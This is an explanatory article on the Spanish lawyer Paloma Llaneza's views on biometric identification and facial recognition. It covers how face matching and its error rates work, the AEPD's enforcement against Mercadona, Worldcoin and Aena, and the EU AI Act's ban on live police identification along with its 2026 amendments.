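# Paloma Llaneza on biometrics, facial recognition and AI-enabled surveillance

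## Llaneza's work on personal data, and how biometric identification works

Biometric identification uses a person's body or behaviour to establish who they are. A computer turns a face, an iris, a fingerprint or a voice into numbers and compares them with stored ones. Phones and banks use it to check that people are who they claim to be. Police forces and some shops use it to pick people out of camera footage. The main EU laws on the subject are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the AI Act, whose bans have applied since February 2025.

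Paloma Llaneza, a Spanish lawyer, has taken public positions on biometric identification and how the law should treat it. Llaneza is also a security consultant and a systems auditor (someone who checks whether an organisation's computer systems work as they should), and heads Razona Legaltech, a consultancy specialising in digital identity, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Paloma Llaneza*, a profile for journalists seeking experts. Llaneza has advised businesses on technology and IT security for more than twenty-five years, according to *Paloma Llaneza*, an author page from the publisher Planeta.

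Some of Llaneza's work is on the rules and standards themselves. According to the author's note to Llaneza's *La identidad digital* (2025), an article in the magazine *Telos*, Llaneza edits digital identity standards for ETSI, a European standards body, and coordinates a group on the EU's new identity regulation at Spain's national cybersecurity forum. The note also lists Llaneza as an expert for the Spanish government's AI sandbox, a programme for testing AI systems under supervision. The ETSI standards cover the European Digital Identity Wallet, a phone app that Llaneza recommends in place of face scans. Llaneza therefore has a professional interest in identity technology, particularly the wallet.

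### The argument of "Datanomics"

Deusto published Llaneza's *Datanomics*, a book for general readers, in February 2019. Its press sheet is a series of questions, such as why a bank might refuse credit to someone who has never defaulted on a debt, and why people feel intimidated when the police identify them in the street but don't mind at all about the location trail they leave on their phones.

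Llaneza argues in the book that engineers spent decades building computer systems to generate no more data than a task needed, because processing capacity was scarce. That restraint disappeared once capacity became cheap. People now hand over hundreds of details, from a phone number to sexual preferences, mostly without noticing. Companies combine these with details from millions of other people to build models that predict behaviour. Google and Facebook use these models to sell advertising, and the models are also used in police systems, financial forecasts and decisions about people's lives.

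Users give up this data in exchange for "free" services, and competition regulators miss the exchange because they look for harm in consumer prices. Outsiders cannot inspect the algorithms because companies protect them as trade secrets. Images serve as training material for the systems, which users help to train each time they fill in a questionnaire, write a paragraph or label a picture.

This suggests an answer to the question about the police. An officer who asks for your papers stands in front of you, and the check has a beginning and an end. The location trail builds up without any encounter, and strangers can later use it without having to ask you. One can object that it is rational to be intimidated by the police, because an officer can detain you and an advertising company cannot. The objection weakens if the trail also ends up in police systems, which is one of the uses the book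 describes.

The press sheet's example is a phone, so applying the argument to face recognition is an inference, though a fairly natural one. A camera that recognises passers-by carries out the officer's identity check with as little fuss as a phone collects locations. The camera is also harder to avoid, because a person can leave a phone at home.

### From a face to a decision

A face recognition system works in five steps. The first is capture, in which a camera takes an image and software finds the face and corrects for its angle and size. The software then computes a template, which in current systems is a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that a neural network produces from the image. Developers train the network to produce similar lists for photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists for photographs of different people.

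The third step is comparison. The system calculates a score for how alike the new template and a stored one are. A common measure treats the two lists, *a* and *b*, as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

score = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score approaches 1 as the arrows get closer to pointing the same way. In the fourth step, the system compares the score with a threshold that the operator chooses. In the fifth, it reports a match if the score is at or above the threshold, and no match if it is below. Someone then has to act on the report, for instance by opening a door or stopping a customer.

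The threshold is needed because two scans of the same face never produce exactly the same numbers. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, explained in a June 2020 note with its EU counterpart, *14 equívocos con relación a la identificación y autenticación biométrica*, that a biometric match is a matter of probability, whereas a password is either right or wrong. The system can therefore match the wrong person (a false positive) or fail to match the right one (a false negative). A higher threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and no threshold eliminates both. Poor light, cheap cameras and face masks make errors more likely, and the AEPD singled out face recognition in public spaces as a setting where error rates rise.

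A facial recognition system can compare a face with one record or with many. In verification, or one-to-one comparison, a person claims an identity and the system checks the face against the single record for that identity. García Castillo's *El impacto de la IA en la prevención del delito* gives the example of unlocking a phone with Apple's Face ID. In identification, or one-to-many comparison, the person need not claim an identity, and the system searches many records to find out who they are. García Castillo considers identification riskier than verification and says it requires more protection. The AI Act calls it remote biometric identification when it happens at a distance and without people's active involvement.

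INTERPOL's facial recognition system, which has run on face images from most member countries since late 2016, can both identify a person and check a claimed identity, according to the organisation's *Reconocimiento facial* (2025).

The more records a system searches, the more likely it is to return a false match, even if each comparison is equally accurate. If a system wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, an impostor has a one-in-a-million chance of passing a one-to-one check. If it compares a face with 10,000 records, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%, assuming the comparisons are independent.

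The rarity of listed people causes a second difficulty. Suppose a shop has 10,000 visitors a day, one of whom is listed. The system detects that person 90% of the time and has a false alarm rate of 0.1% per visitor.

- False alarms: 9,999 × 0.001, or about 10
- Correct alarms: 1 × 0.9, or 0.9

Staff can expect about 11 alarms, of which 10 are wrong. The system makes the correct decision for 99.9% of ordinary customers, but only about one alarm in twelve is right because the other 0.1% still outnumber the one person the shop is looking for. If that person visits once a month, the false alarms continue on the other days, and only about one alarm in 330 is right.

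The shop can raise the threshold. Suppose this cuts the false alarm rate to 0.01% and the detection rate to 80%. On the day of the visit, there would then be about one false alarm for every 0.8 correct ones. That is far better, but an alarm is still more likely to be false than correct. Real rates depend on the cameras, the software and the length of the list, so these figures don't estimate any actual shop's performance. The same problem arises wherever a business scans all its customers for a few listed people, as the Spanish supermarket chain Mercadona did in 2020. In his 2024 talk *Por la cara*, Beltrán Pardo, head of the AEPD's scientific area, asks what it means to be wrong about 5% of users when there are thousands or millions of them. In the shop, it would mean being wrong about 500 people a day.

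### Llaneza on proving who you are

Most of what Llaneza has written about identity concerns verification. In the introduction to the legal manual *Identidad digital*, Llaneza González (2021) describes verification as comparing a means of identification, such as an identity card, with the person who presents it. If that check is weak, nobody can safely attribute a contract or a signature to a particular person. The case for remote checks, given on the manual's back cover, is that in-person checks are inefficient for a business that is otherwise wholly digital, and became dangerous or impossible during the Covid-19 lockdowns.

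The manual includes a full commentary on a Spanish ministerial order of May 2021 on remote identification by video. The order, published in the official gazette (BOE, 2021), calls for certified products that can establish that the applicant is a living person and not an impostor. It also requires staff to check the applicant's details against images of the identity document. This kind of face comparison is one-to-one and takes place at the applicant's request.

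In the 2025 article, Llaneza generalises the point, writing that most online services run on "presumptive identity", meaning that, to keep things quick, they presume users are who they say they are. This presumption is enough for a one-click book purchase on Amazon, but not for a 30,000-euro car. Llaneza proposes graduated verification, in which each transaction requires only as much proof as its value and risk justify. A loyalty card might need a unique identifier and perhaps proof of age, while a mortgage needs income, credit history and full legal identity.

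Llaneza has doubts about the biometric part of such checks. According to the article, deepfakes can get past face verification, and synthetic voices increasingly fool voice recognition systems. Beltrán Pardo's talk describes an older trick, the morphing attack, in which a fraudster blends two people's faces into one image and gets a system to store it as the reference. The system then accepts both people as the same customer.

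The article does not distinguish verification from identification in a crowd. It defines identification as verifying an identity by comparing observed characteristics with stored references. Read literally, that covers both a bank checking a new customer and a camera searching a street, but every situation in the article involves someone who wants a service and offers proof of identity. Llaneza's support for stronger verification is therefore not evidence of support for facial recognition in public places. The warning about deepfakes is not an argument against street cameras either, since the usual objection to those is that they might identify people too effectively.

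The article comes closest to mass surveillance when it discusses who runs an identity system. Llaneza warns that centralised systems such as India's Aadhaar, which has 1.3 billion users, create catastrophic vulnerabilities. She also warns that federated systems, in which several providers vouch for users, can create multiple points of surveillance. The first warning is relevant to biometrics because Aadhaar stores fingerprints and iris scans, though Llaneza does not mention them there.

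### What a stored template gives away

Llaneza was much more explicit about faces in February 2026, after Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez announced that Spain would ban children under 16 from social media. Llaneza's reaction to the announcement appeared in Science Media Centre Spain's *Pedro Sánchez announces that Spain will ban children under 16* (2026). The social network Bluesky had asked Llaneza to prove adulthood by credit card, face scan or identity card before opening a direct message. Llaneza objected to all three options, and said the face scan would protect minors but let large corporations scan everyone's face.

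People in the industry say their systems keep only certain points of the face, in encrypted form. Llaneza answers that those points are what a system needs to recognise the person again, so someone can be "recognised anywhere in the world, even if the photo isn't stored".

The core claim is right, since recognition runs on templates and deleting the photograph does not disable it. The AEPD adds in its note that a template allows a partial reconstruction of the face, sometimes faithful enough for another biometric system to accept it as the original. But "anywhere in the world" leaves out some conditions. To recognise the person, someone must obtain the template, have a camera in the right place and use software that can read that template. Templates from two different neural networks are generally not comparable. The AEPD lists the belief that biometric data are not interoperable as a misconception,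 but the conversion tool it cites handles fingerprints.

A better reply to Llaneza would be that an age check need not create a lasting template. Software can estimate an age from a face and then discard the image. The AEPD accepts that some biometric processing identifies nobody, such as advertising screens that distinguish between men, women and children. It adds that a security breach, a change in the law or unlawful use could lead to the data being used for another purpose. Whether Llaneza or the industry is right therefore depends on what a provider keeps, which users cannot easily check. Llaneza also notes that a large corporation could buy Bluesky tomorrow and keep the data.

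Llaneza prefers the European wallet, which "many of us have been working on for a long time". AEPD's *eIDAS2, the EUDI wallet and the GDPR (I)* describes it as a mobile app for storing, managing and presenting digital attestations. Member states must offer one by the end of 2026. The wallet could produce a QR code proving that the holder is over 16 without giving a name. It would do this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Having worked on the wallet, Llaneza has an interest in it, but that does not affect its technical advantage over a stored face scan.

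Still, the wallet only works for verification, where a person wants something and presents a proof to get it. A shoplifter will present nothing, so the wallet cannot replace a camera that a shop uses to look for shoplifters. The shop would have to justify the camera or do without it.

Llaneza's statement also includes the broader principle that, in matters of digital sovereignty, "no country should have access to the biometric data of our citizens". She probably meant foreign countries, since she was talking about sovereignty and foreign companies. Taken literally, the principle would also rule out Spain's own identity card, for which the police take fingerprints and a photograph.

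### Why Article 9 treats these data as sensitive

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person", subject to exceptions. It places such data in the same class as data on health, religion and political opinions. An ordinary photograph falls into this class once software processes it to identify someone, as happens when a system computes a template, but not merely because it shows a face.

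A person can change a stolen password but not a stolen face, and a breach in one system can open every other system that relies on the same feature. Most people's biometric features are also exposed, so others can capture them from a distance. Without safeguards, the AEPD remarked, this is like having your passwords written on your forehead. The data can also reveal race, emotional state, illness or disability, and the person cannot withhold this information. In the shop example, these risks apply to the 9,999 customers nobody is looking for, because the system has to process their faces to establish that they are not on the list.

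The article covers verification as well as identification, according to the reading Beltrán Pardo presented in 2024. The exceptions include explicit and freely given consent, certain obligations under employment and social security law, and the protection of someone's life. An organisation that qualifies for an exception must still assess how its system could affect people's rights.

Verifying customers by face raises a problem of legal basis even when they open an account willingly. A legal report by the AEPD (2021) examined a project to verify new customers this way, in a branch or online, under the law against money laundering. The project's own sponsors classed the data as special-category and argued that consent could not be the legal basis.

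The prohibition has exceptions. In July 2025 the AEPD accepted biometric access control at the premises of the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's national police forces. *Nuevo informe jurídico de la AEPD sobre el uso de biometría* (2025), from the law firm ECIJA, suggests that this might be a turning point in the authority's approach. But access control at a police building is quite different from the example of the shop, where the camera captures everyone who enters.

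## Facial and iris recognition in Spanish shops and airports, 2020 to 2026

Since 2020 the AEPD has acted against a supermarket chain, a cryptocurrency project and an airport operator over face or iris recognition. These cases are a useful test of a doubt Llaneza raised in December 2023, the morning after EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act. Llaneza doubted that fines are the best protection for democracy when companies include them in their risk analysis and work out which are worth paying. Llaneza proposed encouraging competitive European tools that meet EU standards, and warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *Reactions* (2023) that without them the US would sweep European regulation away or absorb it as "just another cost".

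Llaneza's claim was about foreign technology companies, not supermarkets. None of the five pieces on her Science Media Centre Spain profile is about Mercadona, Worldcoin or Aena, so applying the claim to them is an inference.

The claim comes down to a simple inequality. Suppose a company expects to gain B from a system and faces a probability p of a fine F. It goes ahead if

B > p × F

A one-in-four chance of a €2.5 million fine has an expected cost of €625,000, so a company still gains by installing a system that is worth more than that to it. An order to stop instead reduces the benefit, because the company loses everything it would have gained from then on. If Llaneza is right, companies will probably go ahead despite warnings and change course mainly when an authority makes them.

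### Mercadona

Mercadona told the AEPD about its plans in the last quarter of 2019. The authority expressed "various reservations" about whether the system was legal, according to the news agency EFE in Noudiari. Mercadona launched it anyway on 2 July 2020, in Valencia, Zaragoza and Mallorca, and the AEPD opened an inquiry four days later.

Mercadona's system looked for people who had been convicted for an incident in a store or had a restraining order against them for assaulting an employee. To find them, it scanned everyone who came in, including children and staff, the law firm Hunton says. The company claimed to delete the data after 0.3 seconds, according to ITPro's *Supermarket chain faces GDPR probe over facial recognition system*.

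Quick deletion answers part of Llaneza's complaint about online face scans, which was that companies keep the data they need to recognise someone again. But Article 9 of the GDPR still applies, because the system uses a customer's template to check whether that customer is on the list before deleting it.

A supermarket asked the courts in Barcelona to let it use facial recognition against people whom a court had banned from its premises. It argued that the measure would work, that earlier measures had failed, and that the public benefit outweighed the harm to the people concerned because there would be no general processing of biometric data. The Provincial Court rejected this argument and upheld a lower court's refusal, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. The claim about general processing is the weak point in the supermarket's argument, because such a camera has to measure everyone's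 face.

The AEPD fined Mercadona €2,520,000 in late July 2021. The main violation was the lack of a legal basis, according to Enforcement Tracker's *Mercadona S.A*, an entry in a database of GDPR fines. The entry also cites the articles that require a company to:

- collect no more data than it needs
- tell people what it is doing with their data
- build data protection into the design of a system
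- assess the impact on people before starting

The children show why the first of these matters, since a six-year-old is not going to have a restraining order for assaulting a cashier.

Press reports at the launch put the number of stores at 40, while Hunton's account of the decision gives 48 over several months. Mercadona may have extended the pilot after the launch. The fine works out at €52,500 per store for 48 stores, or €63,000 for 40.

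Mercadona removed the system and ended the pilot, according to OECD's *Mercadona Fined for Unlawful Use of Facial Recognition AI in Stores* (2021). The entry's summary is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence for the details. It attributes the removal to the breach of data protection law but does not specify whether the inquiry or the fine prompted it.

### Worldcoin

Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, offered people cryptocurrency in exchange for an iris scan. It aimed to give everyone on earth a kind of digital identity card that would distinguish them from bots. More than 400,000 people in Spain had signed up, according to *El iris, la contraseña más fiable y peligrosa* (Sánchez Remacha, Calvo Simón and colleagues, 2024).

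These scans were voluntary, like the verification that Llaneza supports for online services, but they also involved identification. A scheme that promises one identity per human must compare each new iris with all the stored ones to make sure that nobody registers twice. At an error rate of one in a million per comparison, a new user would have about a 33% chance of a false match among 400,000 records. Such a scheme therefore needs a feature distinctive enough to make false matches far rarer, and the iris is a natural choice.

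On 6 March 2024, after receiving several complaints, the AEPD barred Worldcoin from collecting biometric data for at least three months. Days earlier, hundreds of young people had queued for scans at a shopping centre in Valladolid, according to *Investigadores de la UVa advierten del peligro de la app* (Sanz, 2024). The legal site Derecho Artificial reports that Spain's National Court later upheld the measure.

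The order also required Worldcoin to block the iris data it had already collected, but blocking the data did not delete it. Llaneza's objection to stored face data, which she made about Bluesky, would apply to this iris data too, so an order to delete is at least as important as an order to stop. A deletion order apparently followed. According to an elDiario.es headline in a collection published by the AEPD, the company will have to delete all the data it collected.

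### Aena

Aena, which runs Spain's main airports, let passengers go through security and board using facial recognition instead of showing documents. In its privacy policy, Aena promises that passengers will no longer have to wait while the person in front looks for a boarding pass. It describes the purpose as verifying identity, but if a passenger presents nothing at the gate, the system has no single record to compare the face with and presumably has to search among enrolled passengers.

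The case began in March 2023 with a complaint from a passenger and the privacy group Fundación Éticas, according to the trade site PPC Land. In November 2025 the AEPD fined Aena €10,043,002, its largest fine, according to Enforcement Tracker's *Aena, S.M.E., S.A.* PPC Land reports a fine of €1.8 million, which conflicts with the other accounts. The AEPD relied on Article 35 of the GDPR, which requires a company to assess the impact of risky data processing before starting it.

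Aena said it would appeal the fine, which it called disproportionate (TodoAlicante, *Aena to Appeal €10 Million Fine Imposed by AEPD*, 2025). In a statement, Aena (2025) said that it had completed its assessments before the programmes began, that no data had leaked and that only passengers who asked for biometric access had used it. The dispute is therefore about whether the assessments were good enough.

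The absence of a data leak doesn't help Aena much, since Article 35 is about what a company examines beforehand. The point about consent is stronger. The AEPD accepts consent only if people have an alternative that doesn't involve biometrics, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers. Aena's passengers could still show their documents, while Mercadona's customers could only shop elsewhere. But the guide also lists proportionality as a condition in every case, and saving a few seconds at a gate is a modest benefit compared with the risks of a face database.

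A safer design was available. In May 2024 the EU's data protection authorities, in the EDPB's *Dictamen 11/2024 sobre el uso del reconocimiento facial* (2024), considered airport face recognition potentially lawful only if passengers keep their facial template themselves or hold the only key to it. The European wallet that Llaneza recommends is based on similar reasoning, as people carry their own credentials.

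### Did the fines work as a cost?

Mercadona's launch fits Llaneza's description fairly well. The company went ahead knowing that the regulator had doubts, and the eventual fine per store was an amount that a supermarket might plausibly spend on security anyway. But the same behaviour also fits a company that sincerely believed its system was lawful. An internal risk analysis with an entry for expected fines would settle the question.

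The AEPD's decisions against Mercadona and Aena also support Llaneza, who describes companies that assess the risk to themselves. Article 35, which the AEPD cited in both cases, requires companies to assess the risk to the people whose data they use. The AEPD found that both companies' assessments of that risk fell short.

The best reply to Llaneza is that Mercadona withdrew its system rather than treat the fine as the price of continuing to scan. A GDPR fine comes with a finding that the practice is illegal. That finding probably mattered more to Mercadona than the €2.5 million, because a company that continues can expect another, probably larger, fine. F in the inequality above is then the first of a series of payments.

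Fines are affordable because they come late, and a company keeps whatever it gains in the meantime. Mercadona was fined more than a year after the launch, and Aena more than two and a half years after the complaint. The order against Worldcoin stopped the activity instead of imposing a fine, and it took effect before a final decision. But it too came late, after 400,000 people had signed up.

Aena's case is the hardest to interpret. Its appeal might mean that it sees the €10 million fine as more than a routine expense, or only that lawyers cost less than the fine. The Spanish state owns 51% of Aena, so about half the cost falls on the state, which also receives the money. The violation concerns the assessment, so Aena might be able to bring back face recognition with a better one.

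Companies can budget for fines only if they can predict them, and the evidence on whether they can is mixed. Aena's fine was four times Mercadona's, although Aena scanned volunteers and Mercadona scanned everyone. But discounts make the final amount easier to estimate. El Cronista reported that the AEPD set fines totalling €160,000 for a gym chain that had made face recognition the only way to enter, then cut them by 40% to €96,000 because the chain admitted liability and paid voluntarily.

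The cases support Llaneza's explanation of why a company might launch a doubtful system. They don't support the stronger idea that regulation becomes just another cost, because Mercadona no longer uses its system and Worldcoin had to stop scanning irises.

### Personal liability and age checks

Llaneza returned to fines in August 2026, after Meta settled a lawsuit by dozens of US states over harm to teenagers. In Science Media Centre Spain's *With Meta’s deal, the ones who stand to gain are the lawyers*, Llaneza calculates that the guaranteed annual payment equals about seven and a half days of Meta's profits. US regulators had fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, and its advertising revenue rose from about $70 billion that year to $196 billion in 2025. Llaneza concludes from this that the fine left the business model untouched. Revenue growth alone doesn't show that, because revenue might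 have grown faster without the fine and the privacy controls that came with it.

Llaneza thinks that breaking up the company and making Mark Zuckerberg personally liable would have changed far more. Commenting in February 2026 on Spain's plan to ban under-16s from social media, Llaneza said that a chief executive who faces personal liability "will think twice", but that criminal liability would only take effect once the executive set foot in Spain. Personal liability would therefore be easier to enforce against Spanish companies like Mercadona and Aena than against the foreign ones that worry Llaneza most.

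The same comments cover age checks, which could bring face scans to far more people than any of the three cases. The government wants to order platforms to verify users' ages, according to Bloomberg's *Spain to Ban Children From Platforms Like Grok, TikTok* (2026). Llaneza objects to the usual methods of checking age, not to age checks themselves. A child can take a parent's credit card. Llaneza also points out that the AEPD has already told hotels that scanning or copying identity cards is excessive, and that guests need only show them.

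Llaneza may concede too much by saying that face scans will protect minors. María del Mar Sánchez Vera, a professor of education who commented alongside Llaneza for Science Media Centre Spain, said young Australians had got round their country's ban by using AI to make themselves look older or by using a photo of their parents. If that is common, face scans collect biometric data from adults and children without reliably keeping children out. A child could also get round the wallet with a parent's unlocked phone, but the wallet doesn't give the platform a scan of anyone's face.

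Llaneza says that age checks which protect privacy are technically possible but "not cheap". If platforms weigh penalties against expenses as she describes, a law that requires age checks without specifying the method will push them towards the cheapest method that complies, which could well be a face scan.

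## What the AI Act prohibits, and Llaneza's criticism of it, 2023 to 2026

Llaneza's remark about fines comes from a longer assessment of the AI Act that Science Media Centre Spain published on 9 December 2023. She does not mention remote biometric identification in it, although other experts who commented alongside her discuss it. Of the five pieces on her Science Media Centre profile, only this one deals with the Act. She does not mention the Act in her 2026 comments on age checks and on Meta's settlement. Her criticism is therefore general, and applying it to face recognition is an inference.

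### What Llaneza expected from the law

Llaneza thought the main effect on business would be limits on automated decisions based on personal data, including profiles of people's behaviour or emotions. Companies would also have to analyse the risks of some models before using them. For users, Llaneza wanted limits on profiling by systems that nobody can inspect or explain. Llaneza also complains about such profiling in *Datanomics*.

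The final text partly confirms this. The Act classes AI that assesses creditworthiness or selects job applicants as "high-risk", so its developers must manage the risks, document the system and allow for human oversight. It does less about emotion recognition than Llaneza's summary might suggest, banning it only at work and in education and treating it as high-risk elsewhere. The Act also defines emotion recognition as working from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so the definition does not cover a company that guesses your mood from what you click on.

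Llaneza connected the Act with a ruling that the EU's Court of Justice had issued that week, which she said declared the German credit scoring system unlawful. The Court ruled more narrowly that producing a score counts as an automated decision under the GDPR if lenders rely heavily on it, and left a German court to decide whether German law validly allowed the practice. But the ruling does support her claim that existing law could manage much of what the Act regulates, since the judges needed only the GDPR to decide the case.

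Llaneza also said that the Act regulates "realities that are already obsolete", and that it was designed for systems built by businesses or states and misses generative AI for consumers. She added that it leaves the enormous risks of foundation models (large models that can serve many purposes) unaddressed. That is hard to reconcile with the final text, which has a chapter on such models. It requires all their developers to publish a summary of their training data and sets stricter duties for the most powerful models. Alfonso Valencia, of the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre, made the opposite complaint the same morning, saying that the rules for large models were so demanding that Europe would be unable to build them. Both were reacting to the agreement before its final text existed.

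Llaneza's most useful point was that "no regulation works anymore without technical implementation and standardisation acts". She added that the battle must be fought over these details. Llaneza edits technical standards, so she was partly arguing for the importance of her own work. Her point was a good prediction for some of the Act's rules on biometrics, but not for its bans.

### The ban on live identification by police

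Police use of biometrics was one of the largest obstacles in the three-day negotiation, and some lawmakers wanted a complete ban, according to Biometric Update's *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*. The result was Article 5(1)(h), a ban with exceptions. It applies only when a system meets all of these conditions:

- It carries out remote biometric identification. This excludes cases where people take an active part, such as a passenger who stops and looks into a scanner.
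- It works in real time, meaning that capture, comparison and identification happen without significant delay. Short delays still count as real time, so police can't escape the ban by waiting a few minutes.
- It operates in a publicly accessible space, which is any physical place open to an indefinite number of people. A privately owned shop or a stadium that charges for entry qualifies.
- Its purpose is law enforcement, by the police or by someone acting on their behalf.

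The ban on live face recognition covers only the use of a system, so a company can still sell one in the EU, subject to the rules for high-risk systems. *Article 5* also bans sorting people by sensitive traits, and that ban covers placing a system on the market as well as using it.

There are three exceptions. The first lets police search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people. The second lets them act to prevent a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a terrorist attack. The third lets them find or identify a suspect, but only for offences listed in the Act's Annex II that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, according to *Article 5*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. The list includes murder, rape and armed robbery, but not theft.

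Even then, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are targeting, and must limit the time and area of the search. They must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. A court or an independent administrative authority must authorise each use beforehand. In urgent cases, police can start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours, according to the text published by the compliance firm Prighter. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. They may never base a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone solely on a match.

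A government that wants its police to use the exceptions must first pass a national law allowing it. That law can be stricter than the Act, or allow only some of the exceptions, but it can't add new ones.

*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, calls the exceptions narrow. Valencia was less confident in 2023, saying the exceptions for police made it difficult to know where the use of these techniques would end up. The exception for suspects does look narrow, since a judge can check an offence against a list. The terrorism exception is looser because it covers "genuine and foreseeable" threats as well as present ones. In a country with a permanently high terrorism alert, police could argue that most large public events face such a threat, and much would then depend on how willing judges are to refuse authorisation.

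### Retrospective identification, verification and private use

The Act treats retrospective identification, in which police search stored footage, as high-risk rather than banning it. Article 26(10) sets a separate authorisation rule for these searches. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, police looking for a particular suspect or convicted person must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence. The offence can be any crime, including theft. The article also forbids untargeted searches with no link to an offence, a threat or a missing person.

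The boundary between live and retrospective identification therefore matters. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) treat a delay as significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding and that each case needs its own assessment.

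Verification is exempt from both the ban and the high-risk rules for remote identification, so most of the identity checks Llaneza writes about fall outside both. The Act doesn't ban private use of remote identification either. Under Article 5 of the Act, Article 9 of the GDPR still governs biometric processing for purposes other than law enforcement.

Three other bans apply to companies as well as the police. The Act prohibits:

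- AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV
- systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons
- systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, religion or philosophy, politics, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life

The last ban has an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. A developer can therefore label the faces in such a dataset by skin colour to check whether a system makes more errors on some groups than on others.

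### The changes of 2026

In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to amend the Act, and the final text followed in July. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed the high-risk rules for uses such as remote biometric identification from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The ban on live identification by police, in force since February 2025, still applies.

The Act's authorisation rule for searching stored footage therefore does not apply until December 2027. The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were not ready, as Llaneza had warned. The bans did not have to wait, because police can obey a ban on scanning crowds without a technical standard.

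The amendment also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. This seems to support Llaneza's complaint about consumer generative AI more than the 2024 text did. In *Victims of artificial intelligence*, an opinion article listed by Science Media Centre Spain, Llaneza wrote that no criminal offence covered synthetic pornography and that investigators lacked the means to handle such cases quickly. She suggested restricting the tools to professional settings and known developers. The EU has chosen a narrower remedy, which bans the abusive use but leaves image generators available to the public.

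Spain presented an AI bill on 26 May 2026. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026) pointed out that the Act applies directly in every member state, so the bans already bind Spanish companies and police. The bill matters for what the Act leaves to national law, including the police exceptions. Congress sent it to its economy committee and set 30 June 2026 as the deadline for amendments, according to Boletín Oficial de las Cortes Generales' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026). The bill is for an organic law, the type Spain's constitution requires for fundamental rights, and needs at least 176 of the 350 votes in Congress.

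According to the government's slides on the bill (La Moncloa, 2026), live identification in public spaces is prohibited except in critical cases and with a court order. The AI Act also allows authorisation by an independent administrative body, so Spain appears to have chosen the stricter option.

The government's March 2025 draft made the AEPD responsible for supervising biometric systems, and Spain's AI agency, AESIA, responsible for most others. Article 74(8) of the Act requires the supervisor of high-risk biometric systems in law enforcement to be a data protection authority or a body with the same guarantees of independence. Duro Millan and Vulpe discuss this role and the oversight of retrospective searches in *Las autoridades de protección de datos y el Reglamento de inteligencia artificial*, a study for the Catalan data protection authority. Lorenzo Cotino Hueso, the AEPD's president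 since 2025, wrote *¿Cuándo “no es no”?* (2025) as a law professor. It sets out criteria for deciding which systems the Act's bans cover.

### A square, last week's footage and a shop

Suppose Spanish police put cameras around a square during a festival and compare everyone who passes with a list of 10,000 wanted people. This meets every condition of the ban, and no exception would apply, because the police are not targeting anyone in particular.

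Now suppose they have good evidence that one named terrorist suspect will be there. If Spain had a law allowing it, a judge could authorise a search for that person in that square on that evening. The restriction to a particular target also makes the system far more accurate. If 20,000 people pass and the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, the expected numbers of false matches are:

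- List of 10,000 people: 20,000 × 10,000 × 0.000001 = 200
- One suspect: 20,000 × 1 × 0.000001 = 0.02

Police would have about 200 false matches in one evening with the long list, but probably none with one suspect.

A week later, the police want to search the recordings. The ban no longer applies, even if the cameras and software are the same, and whether they may search depends on what they are looking for. If the footage shows an unknown man stabbing someone, they can compare his face with a police database without authorisation, because this is an initial identification. If they already have a suspect and want to find everywhere he appeared that week, Article 26(10) requires authorisation. If they want the names of everyone who attended a peaceful protest, the article forbids the search. But Article 26(10) has been postponed until December 2027, so until then the limits on the police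 come from older law.

The Act is thus stricter about identifying people on the spot than about tracing them afterwards. EU lawmakers seem to find a police check more worrying than a location trail, an intuition that *Datanomics* questions. If Llaneza's reasoning about phones also applies to cameras, lawmakers may have got the priorities wrong, because a search of stored footage from many cameras can reconstruct a week of someone's life. However, live identification lets police detain people on the spot, including by mistake, and could frighten people away from a protest altogether. These are good reasons for strict rules on live identification, but they don't justify postponing the rules on stored footage.

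If the shop scans its customers to keep out known thieves, it is acting for its own purposes and not for the police, so the ban on live identification doesn't apply. The GDPR does apply, and the AEPD used it to fine Mercadona in 2021. From December 2027 the shop will also have to follow the high-risk rules, one of which requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. That would help with the false alarms, although a small shop may struggle to find two such people.

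The shop would break one of the other bans if it used face analysis to guess its customers' religion or to monitor its cashiers' moods. But it could monitor its customers' moods without breaking the ban on emotion recognition, which protects people only at work and in education. Article 9 of the GDPR might not protect those customers either, since it covers biometric data used to identify someone, and a camera can count smiles without identifying anyone. The shop would still need a lawful basis for processing their images.

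### Could existing law have done the work?

For shops, Llaneza was largely right that earlier law could manage the problem. The AEPD ruled against Mercadona more than three years before any of the Act's bans applied. A company might try to rely on the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest, but this needs a basis in law, which a supermarket can't create by deciding for itself that catching shoplifters is in the public interest. *Constitutional limits and guarantees*, a legal article prompted by the Mercadona case, examines how far private organisations can use the exception, and what the requirements of a law and of proportionality add.

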